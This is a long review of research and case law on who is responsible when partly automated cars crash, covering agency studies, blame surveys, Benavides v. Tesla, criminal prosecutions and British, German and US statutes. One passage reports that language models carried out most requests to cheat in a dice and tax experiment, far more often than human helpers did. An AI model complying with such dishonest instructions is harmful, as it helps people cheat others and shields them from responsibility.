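These interviews are weak evidence about drivers in general. The ten users came partly from Volvo's staff and partly from a social media group for people interested in technology. It is also easy to tell an interviewer that you feel responsible, so the answers may show only that people know what drivers are supposed to say.

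### Feeling in control

Psychologists use the term *sense of agency* for the feeling of controlling your own actions and, through them, events in the world. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) measured how this feeling changes with the level of automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them an expert at controlling aircraft, supervised a simulated plane that had to avoid other planes. At the lowest of four levels of automation, they chose a new heading, dialed it in and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also dialed the heading in, and at the fourth, it did everything while the person watched.

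After each maneuver, participants estimated the time between the button press and a message that showed whether the maneuver had worked. People usually perceive such a delay as shorter when they caused the result voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. The estimates grew longer with each level of automation, and participants also rated their own part in causing the maneuver lower. However, automation had no significant effect on the estimates when the real delay was only three quarters of a second.

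The ratings are unsurprising, because people who did less had caused less. The time estimates are more informative, because at the three lower levels everyone pressed the same button at the end but still felt less in control when the computer had chosen the heading. A supervising driver who only approves what the car proposes might feel the same way. But the experiment was small, and it did not measure felt responsibility or concern for others.

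Help from a machine can weaken the sense of agency, but it doesn't always. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) reviews a simulator study in which drivers felt less in control even though the system steered only when the car was leaving the road. It also describes a difficult computer game in which players felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken commands, apparently because they did better. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes a similar loss of agency when people delegate to other people. In one experiment, participants felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves.

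A weaker sense of agency would matter more if it made drivers less willing to step in. Ryad Titah's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) describes a study of self-driving cars in which participants' sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to retake control. Overall, participants accepted responsibility for operating the car, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the situation to take over.

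Titah infers that many users may feel encouraged to avoid the responsibility to intervene. The result for sense of agency doesn't support this, because if sense of agency has no effect on people's intentions, losing it wouldn't necessarily make them less willing to intervene. The result for trust instead supports the worry that drivers who are willing to intervene won't notice when they are needed.

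People also don't always do what they intend. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) cites an experiment with more highly automated cars in which people had stronger intentions to intervene when the car drove aggressively, but rarely intervened.

Titah borrows the idea of a *sense of responsibility* from the philosopher Hans Jonas. It means thinking ahead about what your actions may do to other people as well as to you. This is closer to moral judgement than a sense of agency is, because someone can feel fully in control of a car without thinking about anyone else.

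### Faster, closer and too tired

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about how they had changed their driving. All had cars with several assistance features, though many of these were cameras and warnings rather than partial automation. One driver normally went 10 km/h below the speed limit, but set adaptive cruise control at the limit. Others followed the car ahead more closely with cruise control on.

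The same driver said her husband drove at about 120 km/h on rural roads with a limit of 100, because he expected the car to warn him or brake. If she was right, he was relying on an emergency system to justify a risk to other people. But she also said he "doesn't believe in speed limits," so he might have driven just as fast in an older car.

Several drivers admitted using adaptive cruise control when they were too tired to drive safely. One reasoned that it would probably react faster than they would, but acknowledged that they shouldn't have been driving at all. The feature might reduce the danger for someone who would have driven home anyway, as this driver seems likely to have done. But when a driver would otherwise have stopped for the night, the car has influenced a decision it cannot make. Cruise control was also not a dependable substitute for being alert. The same driver once had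 to brake quickly at a red light because the car stopped only behind other cars.

Drunk drivers could reason the same way. The driver in the Philadelphia crash had been drinking and was using BlueCruise, but that doesn't show whether BlueCruise influenced her decision to drive. To find out, researchers could compare how often people drive drunk before and after getting a car with partial automation, and do the same for people whose new cars don't have it.

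Some drivers became more careful. One left more room to avoid setting off the collision warning, and another said that cruise control prevented speeding. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios also cite a 2014 study by Piccinini and colleagues that found no significant change in speed or following distance among drivers with adaptive cruise control. The interviews can show how people justify what they do, but they can't establish how many drivers take more risks or whether the technology is the reason.

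### Telling a machine to cheat

People may find it easier to do wrong through a machine if they don't have to spell out what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by overstating the rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple computer program to do it in one of three ways.

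| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the program which number to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for the program to learn from | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In the first experiment, 597 people used the method the researchers assigned to them. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and dishonesty among them was about the same as in the first experiment. The researchers attribute the dishonesty to vague instructions, which let people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat.

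The dial result probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so a person choosing at random had about a 14% chance of picking it. Some people may also have chosen a middle position without thinking of it as dishonest, though that may be partly how delegation encourages cheating. The drop in honesty from 95% to 75% among people who had to write out explicit rules is harder to dismiss, and the researchers had not expected it.

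In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. They were not significantly more likely to ask the machine to cheat than to ask the person. In a similar experiment with taxes, participants intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and the person 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. How people gave instructions therefore seems to have mattered much more than whether they gave them to a machine.

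Human helpers often refused to cheat, carrying out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for complete dishonesty. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% to 95%. Similarly, a chauffeur can refuse to drive at 80 mph in fog, but a car will often hold any speed its maker allows.

A driver who sets the cruise control to 80 in a 65 mph zone is giving an explicit rule, like the people who told the program which numbers to report. A driver who chooses a mode called "assertive" and lets the car tailgate is doing something more like turning the dial. The dice experiments are therefore a reason to be wary of modes with vague names. But Köbis and colleagues tested people on dice and taxes, not on driving. Claiming a false six put nobody in danger, whereas a driver who lets the car tailgate could be hurt or fined. A direct test would have some drivers set an exact speed and following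 distance and others choose a named mode, then compare the results with how the same people drive manually.

### Sharing the decision

A supervising driver doesn't hand over the whole job, so experiments on shared decisions may be more relevant. *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reports an experiment in which people decided how to divide money with someone who had no say. A person deciding alone could take €12 and leave the other person €2, or give each of them €10 (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018 working paper). In another version, two people made the decision, and the unequal division took effect only if both chose it. In a third version, a computer replaced one of the two and chose the unequal division as often as people had in earlier sessions. A person still received the replaced decision-maker's share, so the second and third versions differed only in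 whether a person or a computer made that choice.

Kirchkamp and Strobel found that people seldom chose selfishly when they decided alone, and did so more often when they shared the decision with a computer. Whether the partner was a computer or a human made no significant difference to their choices or to how responsible or guilty they felt. This suggests that having a partner matters more than whether the partner is a machine. In an earlier experiment by Dana and colleagues, which used only human partners, 65% of people chose the selfish option when two had to agree on it, compared with 26% of those who decided alone.

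The result on felt responsibility is less certain than the published version suggests. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported in a conference version of the paper, *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, that the type of partner strongly affected how responsible people felt.

In the game, a third person lost money only if both decision-makers chose selfishly. Partial automation is similar in that a car hits a stopped vehicle only if neither the driver nor the system brakes in time. In both cases, each can count on the other to prevent the harm. But people in the game knew that choosing selfishly could cost someone money, whereas a driver who glances at the navigation screen isn't choosing to crash.

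People might also delegate because they expect others to judge them less harshly. In a laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found that people who delegated a decision that harmed someone escaped punishment more easily if they chose a machine rather than a person. The 2021 preprint described them as ridding themselves of guilt. The published claim is more careful, because punishment by others is weak evidence of how guilty the delegator feels. But *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (Leib, Koebis and Soraperra, 2025) found that selfish people received about the same punishment whether their advice came from AI or a person.

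Some evidence suggests that people are reluctant to give moral decisions to machines. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which a decision affected a third person. About 27% of people delegated it to a computer and 73% to a human, although the computer copied what people had done earlier. In the dice and tax experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

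### Moral deskilling

The experiments on delegation measure what people do while a machine is involved. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Shannon Vallor raised a longer-term possibility she called moral deskilling. Following Aristotle, she held that people develop good moral judgement through practice, by noticing what matters in particular situations and learning to respond well. If machines take over those situations, people get less practice and may lose the skill or never acquire it, much as craft workers lost skills when factories mechanized their work. Vallor also thought technology could strengthen moral skills if people designed and used it well.

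Applied to driving, her argument is that someone whose car always keeps the distance may get worse at noticing when another driver needs more room. But people who use partial automation mainly on highways still practice many of the most important judgements when they drive in towns, among pedestrians and cyclists. Practice also doesn't always improve judgement, since it can reinforce bad habits such as tailgating.

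To show deskilling, researchers would have to test drivers with the automation off, because bad behavior with it on could have other causes. A driver who follows too closely only when the car is keeping the distance may be trusting the car too much, or may have chosen the wrong setting. Researchers could measure how the same people drive before and after a year of regular use, including how much room they leave cyclists and whether they stop when tired. They could then compare these drivers with similar ones who had no automation. They would also have to separate moral judgement from perception, because a driver who fails to see a cyclist hasn't necessarily become less considerate.

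Some changes seem to persist when drivers lose the automation. Several of the Australian drivers had trouble parking cars without cameras or sensors, and one nearly backed into a pole. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios also cite a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle, in which people who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long looks away from the road after returning to manual driving. These are changes in parking skill and attention, so they make moral deskilling somewhat more plausible but are not examples of it.

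One of the Australian drivers thought that beginners should learn without these systems, so that they understand what to do when the systems aren't available. Vallor's argument also applies most strongly to beginners. An experienced driver may keep the habit of leaving room for others, but someone who learns in a car that keeps the distance itself may never form that habit.

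## Whom do the public and the courts hold responsible?

Surveys and court cases both show that other people mostly hold drivers responsible for a crash, whatever the drivers feel about their own part in it. They differ on how much responsibility the carmaker also bears.

### When the driver and the car make the same mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), had Americans read short stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who watched and was supposed to correct mistakes. Either one could be a person or a machine, and a machine driving with a person watching is roughly partial automation. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. (Some rated the carmaker instead of the car, and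 the researchers combined the two.)

In one story, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on whichever driver made the mistake, human or machine. In the other story, the primary driver heads straight for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both are at fault. The table gives the average ratings for the second story from the first experiment in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018).

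| Who drove | Who watched | Rating of the one driving | Rating of the one watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |

The driving machine does the same thing in the second and third rows, but its rating is about 11 points lower when a person is watching. The person's rating hardly depends on whether the partner is a machine. So participants seem to have blamed the machine less because a human was there, without blaming the human much more. They rated people and machines as about equally competent drivers, and the researchers had no firm explanation for the result.

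The effect shrank as the experiments became more realistic. Across the first two, people received about 17 points more than machines when both failed. The difference was about 11 points when the researchers presented the story as a newspaper article. It was only 2.6 points, with both averages in the high 60s, when they showed such articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. This difference ran in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups, so it is probably real, though very small.

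Awad and colleagues nevertheless predicted that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both the driver and the car failed, and that federal rules might have to make up for this. A difference of 2.6 points is weak evidence for a prediction about juries. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, repeated the prediction in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

Some later research points the other way. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in the same situations. Those cars had no human supervisor, though, so the finding is compatible with the idea that people blame a machine less when they can blame a person instead. Liu, Du and Li (2021) asked people to divide legal liability for a crash modeled on Uber's in Tempe. Only slightly more than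 half thought the human should bear all or most of it.

### Blame for a driver who can't react

In most of these stories, the driver fails to act, and readers aren't told whether she could have. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) added this information in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They recruited 250 people with driver's licenses (median age 25) and excluded 12 who failed attention checks.

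Everyone read about Robyn, whose car has been driving itself successfully for a long time. It meets a situation it doesn't recognize and asks her to take over immediately. She fails to, and the car crashes. Each participant saw one of five versions:

1. Robyn is paying full attention.
2. She looks for a podcast on the car's screen for a few seconds.
3. Her mind wanders for a few seconds to what to have for dinner.
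4. She reads news articles on the screen for a few minutes.
5. She is completely lost in a daydream about holiday plans.

Participants rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether she could take control successfully. Then they rated how responsible she, the car and the manufacturer each were for the accident. All the ratings were out of 100. The coefficients that Beckers and colleagues published imply roughly these averages:

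| Robyn's state | Her awareness | Her ability to take control | Her responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 81 | 75 | 73 |
| Distracted briefly | 38 | 45 | 83 |
| Distracted for longer | 31 | 37 | 90 |

Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less able to prevent the crash, but they held her more responsible for it. The difference in responsibility between brief and longer distraction could be due to chance. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility rating was about 65 points below hers, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. Neither was held more responsible when Robyn was less able to act. Participants held her about as responsible when she was daydreaming as when she was reading the news.

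Once the model accounted for distraction, people's ratings of Robyn's ability barely predicted how responsible they held her. Each extra point of ability was associated with 0.07 points more responsibility, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Beckers and colleagues see a culpability gap, because the distracted Robyn got more blame than her ability to act would justify. They adopt a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and others that a person's responsibility should be no greater than their ability. They argue that if using the automation has reduced the driver's ability, some of the responsibility should move to the automation or its manufacturer.

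### Should blame track ability?

Being less able to act does not always make a driver less responsible. Drunk drivers are less able to brake in time, yet they deserve more blame. Similarly, when Robyn spends several minutes reading the news, she makes herself unable to take over, so participants had a good reason to hold her more responsible as her ability fell.

The daydreaming versions are much better evidence of a gap, since Robyn, like Carla, never decided to stop watching. If participants had been weighing her control over her own distraction, they should have judged the daydreamer noticeably less harshly. The estimated difference was about four points and could be zero, but with around 50 people in each version, the experiment could not rule out a difference of up to ten points. In the published descriptions, the longest daydream lasts "a few seconds," while the matching period of news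 reading lasts minutes. If participants saw that wording, the comparison was not quite fair.

The question that participants answered causes more trouble. They rated how "responsible" each party was for the accident, a term the researchers deliberately kept broad to cover causal, legal and role responsibility as well as moral blame. Somebody who rated Robyn at 90 may have meant that watching the road was still her job while she daydreamed, not that she deserved severe blame. The ability and responsibility scales also don't share a unit, so ratings of 40 for ability and 80 for responsibility don't show that anyone gave her twice the blame she deserved.

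Many participants explained their judgments by saying that Robyn had chosen to use such a car, that she should have expected it to fail sometimes, or that the manual stated what was expected of her. These arguments concern her earlier choices, and they are reasonable if she knew how supervising affects attention. Most participants probably didn't know this themselves. Of the 250 recruited, 201 had never or rarely driven a partly automated car, and the researchers told them nothing about the research on vigilance. The few who mentioned human limitations, such as slow reactions, held Robyn less responsible.

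The experiment gives good evidence that the public overlooks how automation affects drivers, and weaker evidence that the public blames drivers unfairly. Beckers and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would change their ratings if they learned about those effects. A study could easily test this by telling half the participants about them. A trial does something similar on a larger scale, because jurors spend weeks hearing what the driver and the company each knew.

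### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury became the first federal jury to decide a case about a fatal Autopilot crash. Most of the facts were undisputed by then, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes them in detail.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone and reached down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

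McGee told the 911 operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He also said he had known that he, not the car, was responsible for responding to stop signs, but he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no warning about any of them and never braked. Because McGee was overriding the cruise control with the accelerator, the dashboard had displayed a message about 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the emergency braking.

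McGee was plainly at fault, but the lawyers for Angulo and for Benavides' estate only had to show that Tesla was at fault too. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they mainly argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla told owners in the manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car didn't prevent McGee from switching it on elsewhere.

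The evidence about McGee's attention was worse for Tesla. In three months of owning the car, he had accumulated 23 "strikeouts," in which Autopilot shut him out for ignoring its warnings. (Most drivers in the month-long Tesla trial had none.) He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. Carmakers usually foresee inattention only as a statistic about their customers, but Tesla had recorded all of this about McGee and did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

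The lawyers also attacked the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's marketing, but there was no evidence that McGee had seen Tesla's 2016 promotional video, and he didn't think Elon Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. He did say he had probably watched online videos of the car, including one of people driving it with their hands off the wheel.

Tesla had a reasonable argument on causation. People drop phones and look for them in every kind of car, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have done the same without Autopilot and that other drivers run that stop sign without it. But a driver steering by hand at 62 mph can't stay under the dashboard for long without leaving the road, so without Autopilot McGee might have looked up sooner.

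### How 33% became $243 million

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so the trial decided only what Tesla owed. Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm, reports the full damages the jury set, and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports Tesla's share.

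| | Full damages | What Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides' death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla owes only its third of the compensatory damages, which pay for the loss. Because punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, Tesla owes all of those rather than sharing them with McGee.

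If McGee had been the one who died, the same percentages would have left Tesla owing nothing in most US states, where a person who is more than half to blame for an accident can't recover anything from the other party. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. Even if a jury found Tesla one-third responsible in each of those cases, the company would usually pay nothing. The law therefore gives carmakers more reason to worry about the people their cars might hit than about the customers driving them.

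Awad and colleagues were partly right about this jury. Like their participants, it put most of the responsibility on the human, but it also held the manufacturer partly responsible. One verdict is weak evidence either way. According to the Miami Herald, this was the third such trial and the first in which jurors found against Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that the driver in the first trial had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, were standing beside a parked car and had done nothing wrong. That probably helped the case against Tesla, as did the evidence of 23 strikeouts, and few other plaintiffs will have evidence that strong.

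The survey's and the jury's percentages also measure different things. Participants could give both Robyn and the manufacturer 90, while jurors had to divide 100% between McGee and Tesla.

### The appeal

The plaintiffs were willing to settle for $60 million before the trial, but Tesla refused (Fortune, 2025). After the verdict, Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw it out or order a new trial, arguing that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

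Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups supported the appeal, including insurers and technology companies that joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. A manufacturers' association argued that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers added that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).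 The appeal was still open in November 2026, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict and blamed the crash on the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The punitive damages look most vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can be less responsible for a death than someone else and still deserve punishment for its conduct. The better objection is that Florida sets a high bar for such damages. WSHB, a law firm that writes from the defense side, explains that plaintiffs must show intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a standard that Florida courts have compared to criminal recklessness. Tesla repeatedly warned drivers in the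 manual and on the screen, which weakens the case for recklessness, but it also kept giving Autopilot back to a man who had struck out 23 times, which supports that case.

How to calculate any limit on punitive damages is also disputed. Tesla claims that a pre-trial agreement limits them to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue for a three-to-one limit under Florida law, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). If the limit is based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, it would be about $128 million, reducing the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and would make no difference.

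### Drivers in criminal court

Civil juries can divide responsibility by percentages, but criminal courts can't. A prosecutor has to show that a particular defendant committed a crime, and another party's share of the fault doesn't reduce the charge. So far, US prosecutors have charged the person in the driver's seat.

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S when it left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first felony case in the United States against someone using a widely sold partial automation system. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors showed Riad had a hand on the wheel. Data from the car also showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest,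 and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation.

Rafaela Vasquez was the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018. In 2019, a county attorney decided there was no basis for charging Uber. The following year, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

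The Philadelphia BlueCruise driver faces more serious charges, filed in September 2024. They include homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, which carries at least three years in prison. Because that charge rests on her drinking, prosecutors could bring it against the driver of any car, and they don't have to settle how closely a person can supervise BlueCruise. The cases against Riad and Vasquez centered on inattention to an automated system, and both ended in probation.

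Those sentences are weak evidence that the judges saw the drivers as less to blame. Both cases ended in pleas, so no jury decided how far automation excuses a driver, and probation isn't unusual when someone kills through carelessness without intending harm. Vasquez's case is the closest of the three to a moral crumple zone. The NTSB had blamed both her inattention and Uber's safety culture, but only she was convicted. That doesn't make her conviction wrong, since she could have looked at the road. But it is hard to hold a company criminally responsible for its part in the same death when many people made the decisions and none of them was present.

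### What the statutes say

Legislators have begun to write rules for self-driving cars, and Britain's have gone furthest in protecting the person inside. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a car as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. While the feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, such as when it runs a red light. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity," answers to the regulator instead.

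This immunity has limits. Users-in-charge must still be fit to drive, and they remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. They have a set period to respond to the car's request to take over, after which they legally count as drivers again. Under a separate act of 2018, the insurer pays victims when a self-driving car causes an accident and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In 2025, the government said it planned to have the 2024 act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

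German law still counts a person using a highly automated system (roughly Level 3) as the driver. Since 2017, drivers using these systems have been allowed to turn their attention away from traffic, but they must stay ready to notice a request to take over, and to act without one if something is obviously wrong. The car's registered keeper is generally liable for injuries it causes even if nobody made a mistake, and the keeper's insurer pays. The driver is also liable unless they can prove they were not at fault. Legislators doubled the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries caused by a highly automated system, from €5 million to €10 million per accident. A 2021 law requires operators of driverless cars to appoint a person to oversee them remotely.

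The United States has no federal law on who is responsible, so the rules vary by state. Florida treats an automated driving system as the car's operator while the system is on. Under a 2017 Texas law, the system's owner is the operator for the purpose of traffic law. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, they had nobody to ticket. These laws mostly settle who has broken a traffic rule, and lawsuits like Benavides still fall under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

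### Why a Level 2 driver gets no protection

None of these protections covers a person supervising a partly automated car. Under the British act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately, but a Level 2 driver's job is to monitor in just this way. The German rules apply to systems that can detect when a person needs to take over and alert them in good time. Florida's definition requires a system that can perform the entire driving task. BlueCruise meets none of these tests. In Britain, where Ford has offered it since 2023, drivers can legally take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways but can still be prosecuted for careless driving if the car hits someone.

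It makes sense to draw the line here because immunity for supervising drivers would remove a penalty for not watching the road in cars that depend on them to watch it. But carmakers assign the levels themselves, so they also have a good deal of control over who carries the legal risk. A company that claims Level 3 or 4 takes on more responsibility for a feature that may look much the same to the driver.

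Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have further limited the liability of companies that make advanced driver assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances, according to 凤凰网. It died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can reintroduce it in a later session. Such a law would not have changed McGee's legal position in the Benavides case, but the victims might have been able to collect much less from Tesla.

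## What would make it fair to hold the driver responsible?

A law can make supervising drivers responsible for crashes whether or not people are able to supervise a car. Whether this is fair depends on what drivers can do and how much the carmaker helps them do it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have tried to turn this idea into a standard they call meaningful human control.

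### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it usually meant that a commander had to be able to direct the weapon. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader definition with two conditions, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues later applied to cars.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system's behavior responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. These reasons include intentions and plans as well as moral considerations. A car that brakes for a child in the road is tracking a reason that nearly everyone shares, even if the driver hasn't touched the pedal. The relevant reasons are not always the driver's. In *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) imagine a driver who wants to ignore a stop sign to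 get home sooner, and they hope an automated car would stop anyway.

The other condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for what it does. Understanding the system includes being able to use it in practice, so someone who knows the owner's manual by heart but can't take over in time doesn't meet this condition.

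On this account, an engineer may have some meaningful control over a car she will never sit in, and a driver may have very little even with both hands on the wheel. Control comes in degrees, and several people can have some of it at once.

### Who controlled the car in San Antonio?

Everyone on the highway in San Antonio had a reason to want the Ford to slow down for the stopped Honda, and it didn't. But Ford's 65 mph rule also had a good reason behind it, which was to spare the cars behind from sudden braking for a bridge. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a scale that orders reasons by how close they are to the car's behavior. A driver's intention to brake now is very close, a plan to reach a charging station is further away, and the aims of designers and lawmakers are further still. The scale helps to describe a conflict between reasons, but it can't be used to decide which should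 take priority. Ford could have respected both reasons by not offering hands-free driving at speeds where the cruise control ignores stopped cars, so the car tracked those reasons poorly.

Calvert and colleagues apply the tracking condition to the car and driver together, because the driver can brake when the car doesn't. They concluded that tracking had failed in three earlier crashes, two involving Teslas and one involving Uber's test car in Tempe, because neither the car nor the driver braked or swerved in time. By that test, tracking also fails whenever someone crashes an ordinary car by not braking. A better test is whether the car and driver reliably respond to stopped vehicles. The studies of supervising drivers give reason to doubt that they do.

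The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both how the system works and their own responsibility when using it. The San Antonio driver had accepted that watching the road was his job, and the NTSB thought he understood how the system worked. But he didn't know about the 65 mph rule, which made watching the road so urgent, and he couldn't have learned about it from the manual. Ford's engineers knew about the rule, but Ford treated watching for stopped cars as the driver's job.

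Calvert and colleagues found a similar split in the three earlier crashes. They argued that the drivers weren't capable of the monitoring the manufacturers expected. The manufacturers knew their systems' limits, but many used disclaimers to protect themselves, which suggested that they didn't fully see themselves as responsible. This last inference is weak, because a company's lawyers can deny liability while its engineers know that a death would be partly their fault. Ford told investigators that it had chosen the 65 mph rule and explained why. Tracing might therefore lead to people at Ford, even if it doesn't lead to the driver.

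None of this excuses the driver for looking at the screen, since he could have looked at the road for longer. But it would be fairer to hold him fully responsible if Ford had told him that the cruise control did not respond to stopped cars at his speed, and if the monitoring system had detected that he was barely looking at the road.

### Putting numbers on control

Delft researchers have also devised a way to score tracing (described by Santoni de Sio and colleagues). An evaluator rates each person on a six-point scale for four things: how much they operate the car, how involved they are, how well they understand and can use the system, and how well they understand their own moral responsibility. The evaluator takes the highest score anyone received for each of the four, and the lowest of these is the final result.

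The table applies this method to a crash like San Antonio, with invented scores from 1 to 6.

| | Driver | Engineer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the car | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Involvement | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Understanding and using the system | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Understanding their own responsibility | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The final result is a fairly good 4, even though the driver's lowest score is 2 and the engineer's is 1, because the method combines the engineer's knowledge with the driver's sense of duty as if one person had both. If the last two scores had to come from the same person, the result would drop to 3. Without a change like this, a carmaker could score well by keeping its knowledge from drivers and telling them that they are responsible.

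### The overtaking experiment

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure control while people were driving. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and recruited from the university, wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorized steering wheel. The simulated car kept to 50 km/h and overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road, so it repeatedly moved into the path of oncoming traffic. In every automated trial, it also steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and would have hit them if the driver hadn't intervened.

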